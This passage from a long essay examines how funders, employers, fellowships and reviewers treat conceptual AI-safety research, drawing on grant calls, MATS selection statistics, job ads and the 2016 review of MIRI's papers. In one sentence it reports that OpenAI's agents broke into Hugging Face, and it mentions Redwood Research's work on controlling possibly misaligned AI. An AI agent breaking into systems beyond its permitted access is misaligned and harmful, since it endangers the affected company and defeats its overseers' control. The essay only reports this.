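The starred area in the second row is about estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling. It could also count as experimental, since researchers are to check their estimates against brute-force sampling where possible. Coefficient Giving calls it one of its favourite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. The only area devoted to arguments, "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", has a dagger. No area is for interviews or other qualitative research.

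Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for its high bar on conceptual work: the topic has "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". If the first reason is correct, the research deserves the high bar. The second is about the evaluators and matches the discounting argument, under which a high bar can be rational even if the research doesn't deserve it. The funder also says that its choice of areas is biased towards those its evaluators know.

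However, the funder repeats the warning almost word for word for an engineering topic, designing language models that are easier to interpret. Applicants there must build a working model at least as capable as an existing small one and test whether it is more interpretable. The funder is therefore cautious about an experimental area for the same reasons, and the dagger does not mark only arguments.

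In the conceptual area, applicants could, for example, criticise an established research agenda, investigate a neglected threat model or work out when people could safely hand alignment research over to AI systems. They must engage deeply with existing arguments and have a record of clear writing on complex topics. Those who discuss a technical agenda should preferably have done such work themselves, but the criteria do not require an experiment.

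The funder sets stricter requirements for research on the nature of agency, the part of the area closest to agent foundations. Applicants need a strong record of progress in "philosophically challenging domains", and the funder would like them to connect their ideas with experiments wherever possible. Newcomers have no such record and have difficulty building one without money or publications. Under the general conditions, every project must also study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them.

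Coefficient Giving also expects theorists to connect their work to experiments. It thinks experiments are usually a more sensible way than mathematics to answer questions about today's models. It still wants theory for questions that experiments alone cannot settle, such as whether any possible input would make a model misbehave, since nobody can test every input. Researchers who propose a theory of how networks learn must check that real networks don't commonly violate its claims, and should preferably test it first in small artificial models and then in language models.

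In one area of interpretability, the funder prefers proposals that depart substantially from existing techniques, and it warns applicants against small changes that only improve established metrics. It also wants new benchmarks, and would fund a conceptual argument for a research goal as part of a project that ends by turning that goal into a test.

Applicants first had to describe their idea in 300 words, and those who were invited then supplied a fuller plan. The first stage gave enough space to say which experiment one would run on which model, but very little for an argument whose value depends on how it handles objections. To judge such an argument, evaluators probably had to rely more on what they already knew about its author.

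Some conceptual work could go elsewhere. In *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, the funder invited work on law, international governance and strategic analysis, among other subjects. It judged proposals by six criteria:

- theory of change (how the project would lead to its intended effect)
- track record
- strategic judgement
- project risks
- cost-effectiveness
- scale

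A listing for a later governance call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (deadline January 2026), includes "conceptual & empirical research" as a relevant skill. Counting conceptual awards only in the technical programme would miss those made under the governance call.

### Other funders

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund for independent alignment research. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that the fund had over £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant cannot have been much above £450,000, and was lower if the institute kept some of the money for the second round it planned for that summer.

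The fund is more open to theory. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the research covers economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity, and grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI, which has no say in the selection, said a healthy field needed independent teams to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas". Most of the listed disciplines have agreed ways to check a result, usually a proof or a formal model. Someone who can turn an argument about deception into a game with defined players and payoffs fits these disciplines more clearly than someone who argues in prose.

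Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research, and its 27 grants in 2025 came from a $10 million programme for foundational work on AI safety. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals in every field on their intellectual merit and broader impacts, neither of which requires a benchmark. It also ran a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy and a partner foundation, and announced the first $10.9 million of awards in 2023. The programme was for designing systems that engineers can show with high confidence to be safe, an aim that suits research based on proofs and tests better than philosophical research.

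The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. His stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, as well as "positive moralities" and safety specifications for AI. Several recommenders assess each applicant. The fund says its process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone moderately likes.

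This rule can matter a great deal for projects that judges disagree about. Suppose five recommenders give one project marks of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all give another project a 4. A panel that averages the marks would choose the second project (4.0 against 3.4), while a fund that looks for a strong supporter would choose the first. If people do disagree more about conceptual proposals, those proposals should do better under this rule, but so should bad ideas with one enthusiastic supporter. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, is adopting the same process with four rounds a year.

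Independent researchers often depend on much smaller funders. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the fund's giving at only about $3 million and notes possible delays because the fund is in a transitional period. At Manifund, chosen individuals each decide on grants alone, sometimes within days. An applicant with an unusual argument needs to convince only one of them, but the average grant of $26,000 would not support most people for a year.

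### Sorting awards by method

The bulletin does not break down any funder's total by method, so it does not show how much went to theory, philosophy or social science. The award lists would help only partly, because the largest awards often go to whole organisations.

Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research is hard to classify as either experimental or conceptual. Redwood tests ways to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, and it was one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But Coefficient Giving's guide to its own funding call also cites Redwood's blog as a model of conceptual writing. Labelling the grant "experimental" would hide the money spent on conceptual writing, and any percentage split would be a guess.

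This grant is about as large as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 89 awards in 2025 combined. If it were added to them, it would make up about half of the money, so a classifier's decision about this one grant could greatly change the result.

Joint funding also makes grant records harder to combine. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, for both research and field-building. Researchers who combined these funders' lists would have to separate research from field-building and count each contribution only once.

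Conceptual work's share of funding also understates how many people do it. Suppose a conceptual researcher costs $100,000 a year and an experimental researcher costs $400,000, of which $300,000 is for computing. A funder who supports 20 of each spends $2 million on the first group and $8 million on the second. Conceptual work then receives 20% of the money but accounts for half of the researchers. A fair count would include the number of people as well as the money spent, and would list computing separately.

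### Two closures and a change of course

Three well-known institutions that did conceptual work have closed or moved away from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. It helped establish the study of risks from advanced AI and closed in April 2024. Its closing statement described growing administrative difficulties with its parent faculty, the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty barred the institute from fundraising and hiring starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

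The university acknowledged the institute's contribution to the field and presented the closure as a decision about how to organise research. It did not cite a lack of donors, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy had recommended up to about £13 million for the institute. The episode shows that an institute doing conceptual research can have willing funders and still be unable to spend their money, because its host controls appointments. A faculty might treat an institute differently if it valued the work more, but the stated reasons do not establish that.

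The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, closed in 2025. Its philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources, and AI was only one of their subjects. Its closure removed some academic posts for people who might write about AI risk, but it is weak evidence of how anyone assessed safety research.

In January 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. They had concluded that alignment research, including MIRI's own, was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and they wanted governments to halt the development of the most advanced systems. In late 2020, they had said that a research programme begun in 2017, which included engineering as well as theory, had largely failed.

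MIRI had also attracted large gifts. Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million for it in 2020, despite an unfavourable review of its research four years earlier, and a cryptocurrency donor gave about $15.6 million in 2021. The institute's leaders, who were well placed to understand the research, lost confidence in it. Their judgement gives some support to Coefficient Giving's doubts about tractability, but it rested partly on a forecast of how soon dangerous AI would arrive, and sound research can still be a poor choice if it is too slow to finish in time.

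### Why the share might be small

If conceptual work does receive little money, one explanation is that funders avoid what they cannot evaluate. Coefficient Giving's own statements are the best evidence for this. Its doubts can affect the whole field because it gave about three-quarters of the 2025 total in the bulletin, which leaves applicants it rejects with much less money to apply for elsewhere.

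The competing explanation is that conceptual work is cheap, few people are qualified to do it, and dedicated donors have supported it well. The gifts to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute fit this account. However, both were established institutions with famous founders, and MIRI has since left the field while the Future of Humanity Institute has closed. Past gifts to them are weak evidence of how an unknown philosopher would fare today.

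Coefficient Giving has one remedy that fits both explanations. For entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, another area with a high bar, it would consider three- or six-month grants for applicants to develop a full proposal and discuss it with advisers. Such a grant pays for thinking and writing, gives evaluators more than 300 words to judge, and costs little if the idea fails.

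Choosing between the explanations requires data on rejected applications as well as awards. At Coefficient Giving, some applications that might have been rejected were never made, because its staff usually find grants through their own research instead of waiting for people to apply. A philosopher they never approach would appear in neither group.

The 2025 call attracted written applications, so Coefficient Giving could publish how many expressions of interest it received, invited and funded in each area. These figures could understate interest in the areas marked with a dagger, because the funder advised anyone considering more than one area to avoid them. Suppose 100 people had ideas for conceptual projects, and 60 of them followed the advice and proposed experiments instead. The records would show only 40 conceptual applications. If the funder accepted these at the same rate as the rest,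 the success rates would not show that the advice had reduced the number of conceptual proposals.

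## Hiring records and the testimony of researchers

A salaried researcher can work on an argument for a year without publishing anything, so employers could support some of the work that conferences and funders neglect. Job advertisements show what skills employers want, and one large training programme has published figures on the applicants it turned away. Researchers' own accounts are harder to check, but they cover decisions that are not recorded elsewhere, such as a decision not to start a project.

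### Advertisements at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruits for both safety and capability research. Its alignment jobs are for people who run experiments. A July 2026 copy of its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listing requires strong software or machine-learning engineering, experience of empirical research and proficiency in Python. One sample project involves running experiments on debate between AI systems. Someone who could have written the original proposal for debate but could not code those experiments would not meet the requirements.

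Anthropic puts less weight on degrees and publications. In January 2026, it asked alignment candidates for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Research papers and experience with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, were advantages but not requirements. A good programmer who had published only on forums could apply, but a philosopher who had written no code would struggle even with ten journal articles.

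In June 2026, Anthropic advertised a salary range of $350,000 to $500,000 for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and $350,000 to $850,000 for *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*, a job training the company's main models. The maximum was 70% higher for the capability job. However, a wide range may cover several levels of seniority, so two equally experienced people might still earn the same. The ranges also change a lot. The range for alignment work was $280,000 to $600,000 in a 2024 advertisement, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, and $315,000 to $340,000 in January 2026.

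Both jobs consist of experiments and engineering, so they differ in aim rather than method. The difference in pay doesn't show what Anthropic would pay for research that consists of argument, or what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute pay for either kind of work.

### Philosophers at AI companies

Few philosophers could meet those requirements. Yet a growing number of AI companies have been hiring philosophers, according to *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had just hired "a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

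In March, Daily Nous' list *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) named four philosophers at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind. One of the four is Joe Carlsmith, who sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In July the site added that Harvey Lederman, on leave from the University of Texas, was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character".

Philosophers who work for AI companies do a range of jobs. In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, describes leading the team that shapes Claude's character. She is also the main author of its "constitution", which sets out how the model should behave and why. Jackson Kernion leads Anthropic's human feedback programme, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026). Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who consults for AI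 firms, wrote under the Daily Nous list that he gives models moral dilemmas and evaluates their arguments, and that the programming is "completely beyond" him.

These companies pay for philosophical skill, but much of this work also improves a commercial product. A philosopher who writes a model's guidelines has a different job from one who investigates whether a safety plan rests on a mistake. Some critics suspect that companies hire philosophers partly for appearances, a practice that The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* calls "ethics-washing".

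The five philosophers on the list are also a very small share of Anthropic's staff. A job-board copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer* advertisement gives the company's size as 5,001 to 10,000 employees, so they would be at most 0.1% of the total. Philosophers' share of the safety researchers must be larger, because the list is incomplete and many employees do no research. One reader of the list, who was finishing a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, wrote that most of the positions they found required hands-on programming. That is only one person's search, but it is consistent with Anthropic's advertisements.

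### What safety teams want from recruits

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with established safety researchers. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and others in the field. They described three types of recruit. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, "Connectors" develop new ideas that link theory to experiments, and "Amplifiers" manage people and projects.

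Safety teams at the largest AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's vision and had little need for a second. Few employers were looking for Connectors, though most would make an exception for someone with a record of influential ideas. One interviewee complained of "'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". Funders of independent researchers also wanted more proposals on established directions and fewer new agendas.

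Connectors faced low demand, and many inexperienced ones were applying to MATS and similar programmes. They were also hard to assess. yams and colleagues suggest comparing two Iterators by counting their papers or code contributions, or by seeing who finished a programming test faster. Most interviewees thought identifying a good Connector took extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. An employer with hundreds of applicants can't do that for each one, and may reasonably prefer people whose ability is easier to see. Some good Connectors would then be passed over, as in the discounting argument.

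Most Connectors can design and run experiments, so a Connector is not quite the same as a conceptual researcher. A philosopher who cannot do this may be even less employable than these interviews suggest. Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, but they rated Connectors more highly than companies or small organisations did, and they valued research that links current language models to older ideas about AI.

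MATS interviewed another 23 people in late 2025. Employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments. An experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which AI agents searched for training methods while people defined the targets, gives some support to this prediction. However, the expected shift does not help someone who needs a job now. A reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, and MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

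The same interviewees trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a colleague's strong endorsement, more than credentials, interviews or publications. They said that senior researchers can supervise only a few newcomers, so a bad hire wastes scarce supervision time. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, and one remarked that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A good philosopher from outside the field would therefore be at a disadvantage.

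Both studies summarise impressions without counting answers. MATS chose the interviewees, nearly all of whom had succeeded in the field, and did not interview people who had looked for work in safety and given up.

### How one programme selects people

MATS publishes unusually complete figures on its applicants. It accepted 33% of them in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment under *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the following numbers.

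| Track of interest | Applicants | Ranked by mentors | Offered a place | Offers per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows overlap, and the 36 offers in the theory row are not 36 places for theorists. Of the 126 successful applicants, 107 had chosen the empirical track and 19 had not. At least 17 of the 36 must therefore have chosen the empirical track as well.

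Subtracting the applicants who chose the empirical track from the total leaves 520 who did not, which avoids overlap between the groups. Mentors ranked 42 of these 520 (8.1%), close to the 8.7% they ranked in the empirical group. However, 73% of the ranked applicants in the empirical group received offers, compared with 45% of those in the other group. The number of places limits offers, so this difference may reflect MATS having fewer places outside empirical research rather than what mentors thought of the applicants. The 520 include policy specialists and engineers as well as theorists, so the success rate for theorists alone could differ.

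For the empirical track, a language model first scored each application. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The two kinds of engineering together make up 28% of the score (0.35 × 0.80) and mathematics 7%. Suppose a philosopher gets 9 out of 10 for research, 2 for each kind of engineering, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. A programmer gets 6 for research, 8 for each kind of engineering, and the same marks as the philosopher for mathematics and soft skills. The philosopher scores 6.5 overall and the programmer 6.6. MATS also multiplies the research mark by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is far from the mentors' subject, which would reduce the philosopher's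 score to 4.7. Engineering skill is a sensible requirement for running experiments, but a conceptual researcher gains little by applying to this track as a second option.

MATS has also used a coding test from CodeSignal. In three cohorts, MATS (2026) found that the test predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But fellows' scores barely correlated with their mentors' later ratings of them. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

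Coding skill may still matter despite the lack of correlation, because only admitted people have mentor ratings. If most of them did well on the test, there is no way to tell how low scorers would have performed. Everything in the applications together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A publication record was the most consistent predictor.

### What became of former fellows

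MATS reports that 80% of the fellows who finished its program before 2025 work on AI safety or security. In its 2024 analysis of alumni, MATS listed three whose work at the time it classed as capability research, including two involved in pre-training at Anthropic.

A little over a quarter of former MATS fellows, 123 people, replied to a 2025 survey by the programme. Among the 106 whose answers MATS broke down by cohort, about 64% had published something since the programme and about 33% had a paper at a leading conference. Respondents most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people) and strengthening their résumé (30), followed by professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, and recent fellows had had less time to publish. MATS did not separate the results by track, so the survey does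 not show whether theorists fared worse than experimenters.

Fellows still worry about publications even though employers say they rely more on references. At the end of the 2023 programme, 75% of scholars told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment. MATS also uses publication measures to advertise itself, listing more than 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an organisation-wide h-index of 37 in its call for summer 2026.

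### Universities

University committees usually look at publications, outside letters, grants and teaching. Computer science departments treat papers at leading conferences much like journal articles in other fields, while philosophy departments generally expect articles or books. A researcher whose best work is on the Alignment Forum may have none of these publications. A position paper accepted at ICML is a conference publication, but a committee can still give it less weight than a paper with new results.

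The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, might help. It recommends that universities not judge researchers by journal-based measures such as the impact factor, and that they consider other outputs, including datasets and software. In machine learning, however, evaluators usually use the name of a conference as a shortcut, rather than an impact factor. A computer-science department could follow the advice on journals and still sort candidates by how many NeurIPS papers they have.

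The UK's Research Excellence Framework helps determine how much public research money each university receives. In its 2021 round, panels of academics graded work for originality, significance and rigour, and universities could submit working papers and website content as well as articles. In principle, a forum post could have earned the highest grade. But universities choose what to submit, and a department that expects a panel to doubt a post's rigour will submit something less risky. The framework also assesses universities' research rather than individual careers, so appointment committees can still use other standards. It is unknown how far these rules have changed appointments in AI safety.

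Academic attitudes toward AI safety have changed. David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. Older complaints about academic hostility may be outdated, at least for technical work.

### Short projects or concrete progress

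The forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that safety research should become a respected academic field. Its author accepts that universities are bureaucratic and encourage a race to publish, but thinks academia also forces researchers to make concrete advances. To write a paper, they must define a problem precisely enough to solve part of it, when they might otherwise stay with "high-level ideas about how we would like things to turn out".

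One commenter replied that the need to publish pushes academics towards parts of the problem they can work on quickly with current systems, and away from the uncertain, longer-term work of understanding its core difficulties. The author conceded that some of this would happen, but thought it better than the present situation, in which nobody could measure much progress. Another commenter doubted that wanting the field to be more concrete would make it so, since researchers were still searching for the right way to frame its problems.

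The second commenter said that researchers outside universities had made most of the progress in mechanistic interpretability. The author answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Both examples concern technical methods, so they do not settle whether universities are good places for conceptual work. Neither side described a case in which a committee had rewarded a short project over a deeper one.

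A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they doubted they could publish. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar for claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than for claims about its downsides. If that is accurate, both conceptual and experimental work on risks would suffer. Both sources were anonymous and described only OpenAI.

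### What machine-learning researchers leave out

In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) provide testimony from 30 people and describe the sample in detail. To design a guide that helps researchers recognise and explain the limitations of their work, they interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers and 6 experts from neighbouring fields. Another 4 researchers tested the guide and completed a survey.

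Over half of the participants said they feared that reviewers would reject their papers if they admitted limitations. One disclosed only a few of the limitations they knew of, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Several had played down or left out limitations because reviewers valued generalisability. One said that "you want to overemphasize your generalizability—even if it isn't necessarily true."

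Conceptual safety research often concerns exactly where a result stops holding, for example whether a method that works on today's models would work on a system that understood it was being tested. The interviews suggest that experimental researchers may think about such limits but leave them out of their papers. One participant found it hard to mention a few caveats without the paper "turning into a total philosophical paper". Another could have written two more pages on whether their dataset represented different cultures, but thought this would waste a machine-learning audience's time. If such self-censorship is common, researchers do more conceptual work than they publish.

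How common this is remains uncertain. Smith and colleagues recruited the 20 researchers through Twitter, where people already interested in limitations may have been more likely to volunteer. Of the 30 participants, 22 were in the United States. The study was not about AI safety. It also recorded participants' beliefs about reviewers, who may be more tolerant of honest caveats than authors fear.

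Smith and colleagues required the 20 researchers to have written and reviewed at least one peer-reviewed machine-learning paper. That excluded anyone who had tried to publish but never succeeded, and the study did not set out to find people who had left research. People in either group could describe the strongest penalties, if there are any, but they could also blame reviewers for rejections that were due to weak work.

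MATS is well placed to find some of them. It waitlisted 63 applicants in summer 2026, all of whom mentors had considered good enough to rank. Of these, 23 had not chosen the empirical track.

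## Conceptual safety work judged by outside reviewers, prizes and forums

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned reviews of MIRI's theoretical papers and published many of the reviews, which show in unusual detail how outsiders judge this kind of work. Prize judges and forum voters also assess it directly, but they usually explain their judgments much less.

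### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

While Open Philanthropy was deciding whether MIRI's agent foundations research deserved a large grant, it asked MIRI for noteworthy recent results. MIRI sent four papers and one unpublished result, favoring work by newer staff. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, and the other concerned how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

The funder recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all technical advisers to the funder, also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

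The outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions, according to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), a reply by MIRI's executive director. The reviewers considered whether the arguments were reasonable and the results new, how hard the results were to obtain, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computation. The advisers considered how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much more work of this kind would reduce the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy therefore had separate judgements of technical quality and importance, which conference reviewers usually combine in one recommendation.

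Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016) covers these papers:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* is about software that checks a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel proved that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The paper works around this with a tower of systems, each making a slightly stronger assumption than the one it checks, and builds the tower in an existing theorem prover.
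- *Inductive Coherence* is about giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has settled. It seems reasonable to give a very distant digit of π a one-in-ten chance of being 7, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the digit is already determined. The paper defines a standard for such probabilities and an algorithm that meets it.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about forecasts whose outcomes arrive later and later. If the outcome of forecast *n* arrives after e*ⁿ* steps, a forecaster has seen only 13 outcomes after a million steps. The paper shows that no method can always match the best available forecaster, but that one can do so eventually under strong assumptions.

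| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisers on its promise for safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | One reviewer, who called it an important milestone | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Two reviewers, neither much impressed | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Two reviewers, both largely negative | Either "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

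The reviewer of *Proof-Producing Reflection* estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. An adviser also found the paper technically impressive but was "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems. A single overall score would not have shown this difference between technical quality and relevance to safety.

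The two outside reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* reached similar verdicts but disagreed about how difficult and how new its results were. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct proof. One knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, while the other cited earlier results that covered them.

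Open Philanthropy concluded that the papers were technically nontrivial but, except for *Proof-Producing Reflection*, unimpressive. Reviews of the fourth paper were very mixed, and the funder did not publish them. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems use deep learning, so the advisers were right to give weight to that possibility.

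### Were the objections relevant?

Some reviewers asked for practicality that MIRI had not tried to provide. One noted that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* takes doubly exponential time. If step *n* needs 2 to the power of 2*ⁿ* operations, step 5 needs about 4 billion operations and step 10 needs a 309-digit number of them. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm, and that even an extremely slow one was progress because the existing ideal methods could not be computed at all.

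This resembles the complaint that reviewers demand irrelevant experiments, but the reviewers also raised stronger objections. One argued that a theory meant to deal with limited computing power nearly defeats its own purpose by assuming unlimited computing power. An adviser added that a guarantee about what a system will eventually conclude is of little help in understanding a system that has to act after a fixed amount of thinking. Both objections concern the argument itself, so MIRI could not answer them by adding a benchmark.

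In another exchange, a specialist reviewer helped improve a paper but missed one of its examples. The reviewer found gaps in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence*, and MIRI posted clarifications and updated the paper. The reviewer also asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives each forecaster less weight as its errors accumulate. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to make this method fail. In the example, one coin toss determines a long run of identical outcomes, and the method receives them only when the run ends. After a run of heads, it predicts heads with near certainty, although a new toss will determine the next run.

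MIRI often agreed with its critics about the papers. Soares called the harshest outside review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. He thought the main disagreement was over how hard it would be to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, and over whether basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* likewise says MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new methods more principled than current machine learning. An outside expert in logic or online learning could check a proof without special knowledge of those questions.

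Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained the motivation in a comment on a post by adamShimi. He argued that someone who does not understand whether a machine could in principle play perfect chess is poorly placed to design a good chess program. Confusion about the basics of decision-making similarly suggests that researchers are not ready to find good designs for safe AI. He also conceded that MIRI had done "a terrible job" of explaining what the research was for, so reviewers who missed its purpose were not solely to blame.

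### Predictions made before the reviews

Before the reviews arrived, Soares estimated how outside reviewers would respond.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unpublished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Based on earlier conference reviews, he expected most reviewers to find the mathematics correct but not obviously hard, and to not quite understand the problem. He was right that the response would generally be lukewarm. But he gave *Proof-Producing Reflection* only a 10% chance of a good review, and it impressed its reviewer more than any of the other papers did theirs.

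MIRI also expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, such reviews should change a funder's mind very little. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 30% chance that the research is valuable, and that lukewarm reviews are 80% likely if it is valuable and 90% likely if it is not. After lukewarm reviews, the probability is

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 28%

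An enthusiastic review would be twice as likely for valuable research as for other research (20% against 10%), so it would raise the probability that the research is valuable to 46%. On these assumptions, the funder learns much more from the rare enthusiastic review than from the usual indifferent one. But supporters of any disappointing field could make this argument, so the assumption that outsiders respond similarly to good and bad work needs its own evidence.

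In an email written before the reviews, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected that techniques people could really use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have come up with them. He thought difficult proofs were more often a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, reviewers who were asked how hard a result was to obtain would give the best ideas low marks. Scott Aaronson and colleagues had made a similar complaint about theoretical computer science. Yudkowsky's email doesn't explain how a reviewer could tell a simple idea that matters from one that doesn't.

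Reviewing one paper at a time may also have hidden some of the value. Soares found neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* showed how to respect logical relations, for example by giving incompatible claims probabilities that add up to no more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* showed how to learn patterns, such as 3 and 5 being equally common among the digits of π. The simple methods for these two tasks seemed incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to a more general result called logical induction. Soares had counted the pair as one of MIRI's five best results. The funder counted them as two, which left out another paper that Soares thought more likely to impress.

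### One enthusiastic reviewer

Despite its doubts, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. The funder had considered $1.5 million a year for two years. It justified the smaller grant partly by its uncertainty, since few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and partly by MIRI's early role in describing the problem of aligning AI with human values. It also wanted to compensate MIRI for the staff time spent on the review.

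Open Philanthropy said that it would probably need a stronger case within two or three years to continue its support. It increased its support sooner than that, recommending another $3.75 million over three years in 2017, which was two and a half times as much per year. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as enthusiastic. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since made several other grants in AI safety.

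The funder's advisers were still sceptical on balance. The review had convinced the funder that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", though it probably would not. A funder willing to accept many failures for one great success can reasonably act on that chance. But a funder who keeps asking people will eventually find an enthusiast. If each of 13 reviewers independently has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about worthless work, at least one will be enthusiastic 75% of the time (1 − 0.9¹³). The reviewer's reputation makes it less likely that the enthusiasm arose by chance, but readers cannot check the reasons for it because the funder published only a summary of the review.

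"Logical Induction" persuaded a funder, but the grants do not show that the enthusiastic reviewer was right about its practical value. Funding a paper does not establish that it makes AI systems safer, and MIRI itself later put policy ahead of research.

### A prize for eliciting latent knowledge

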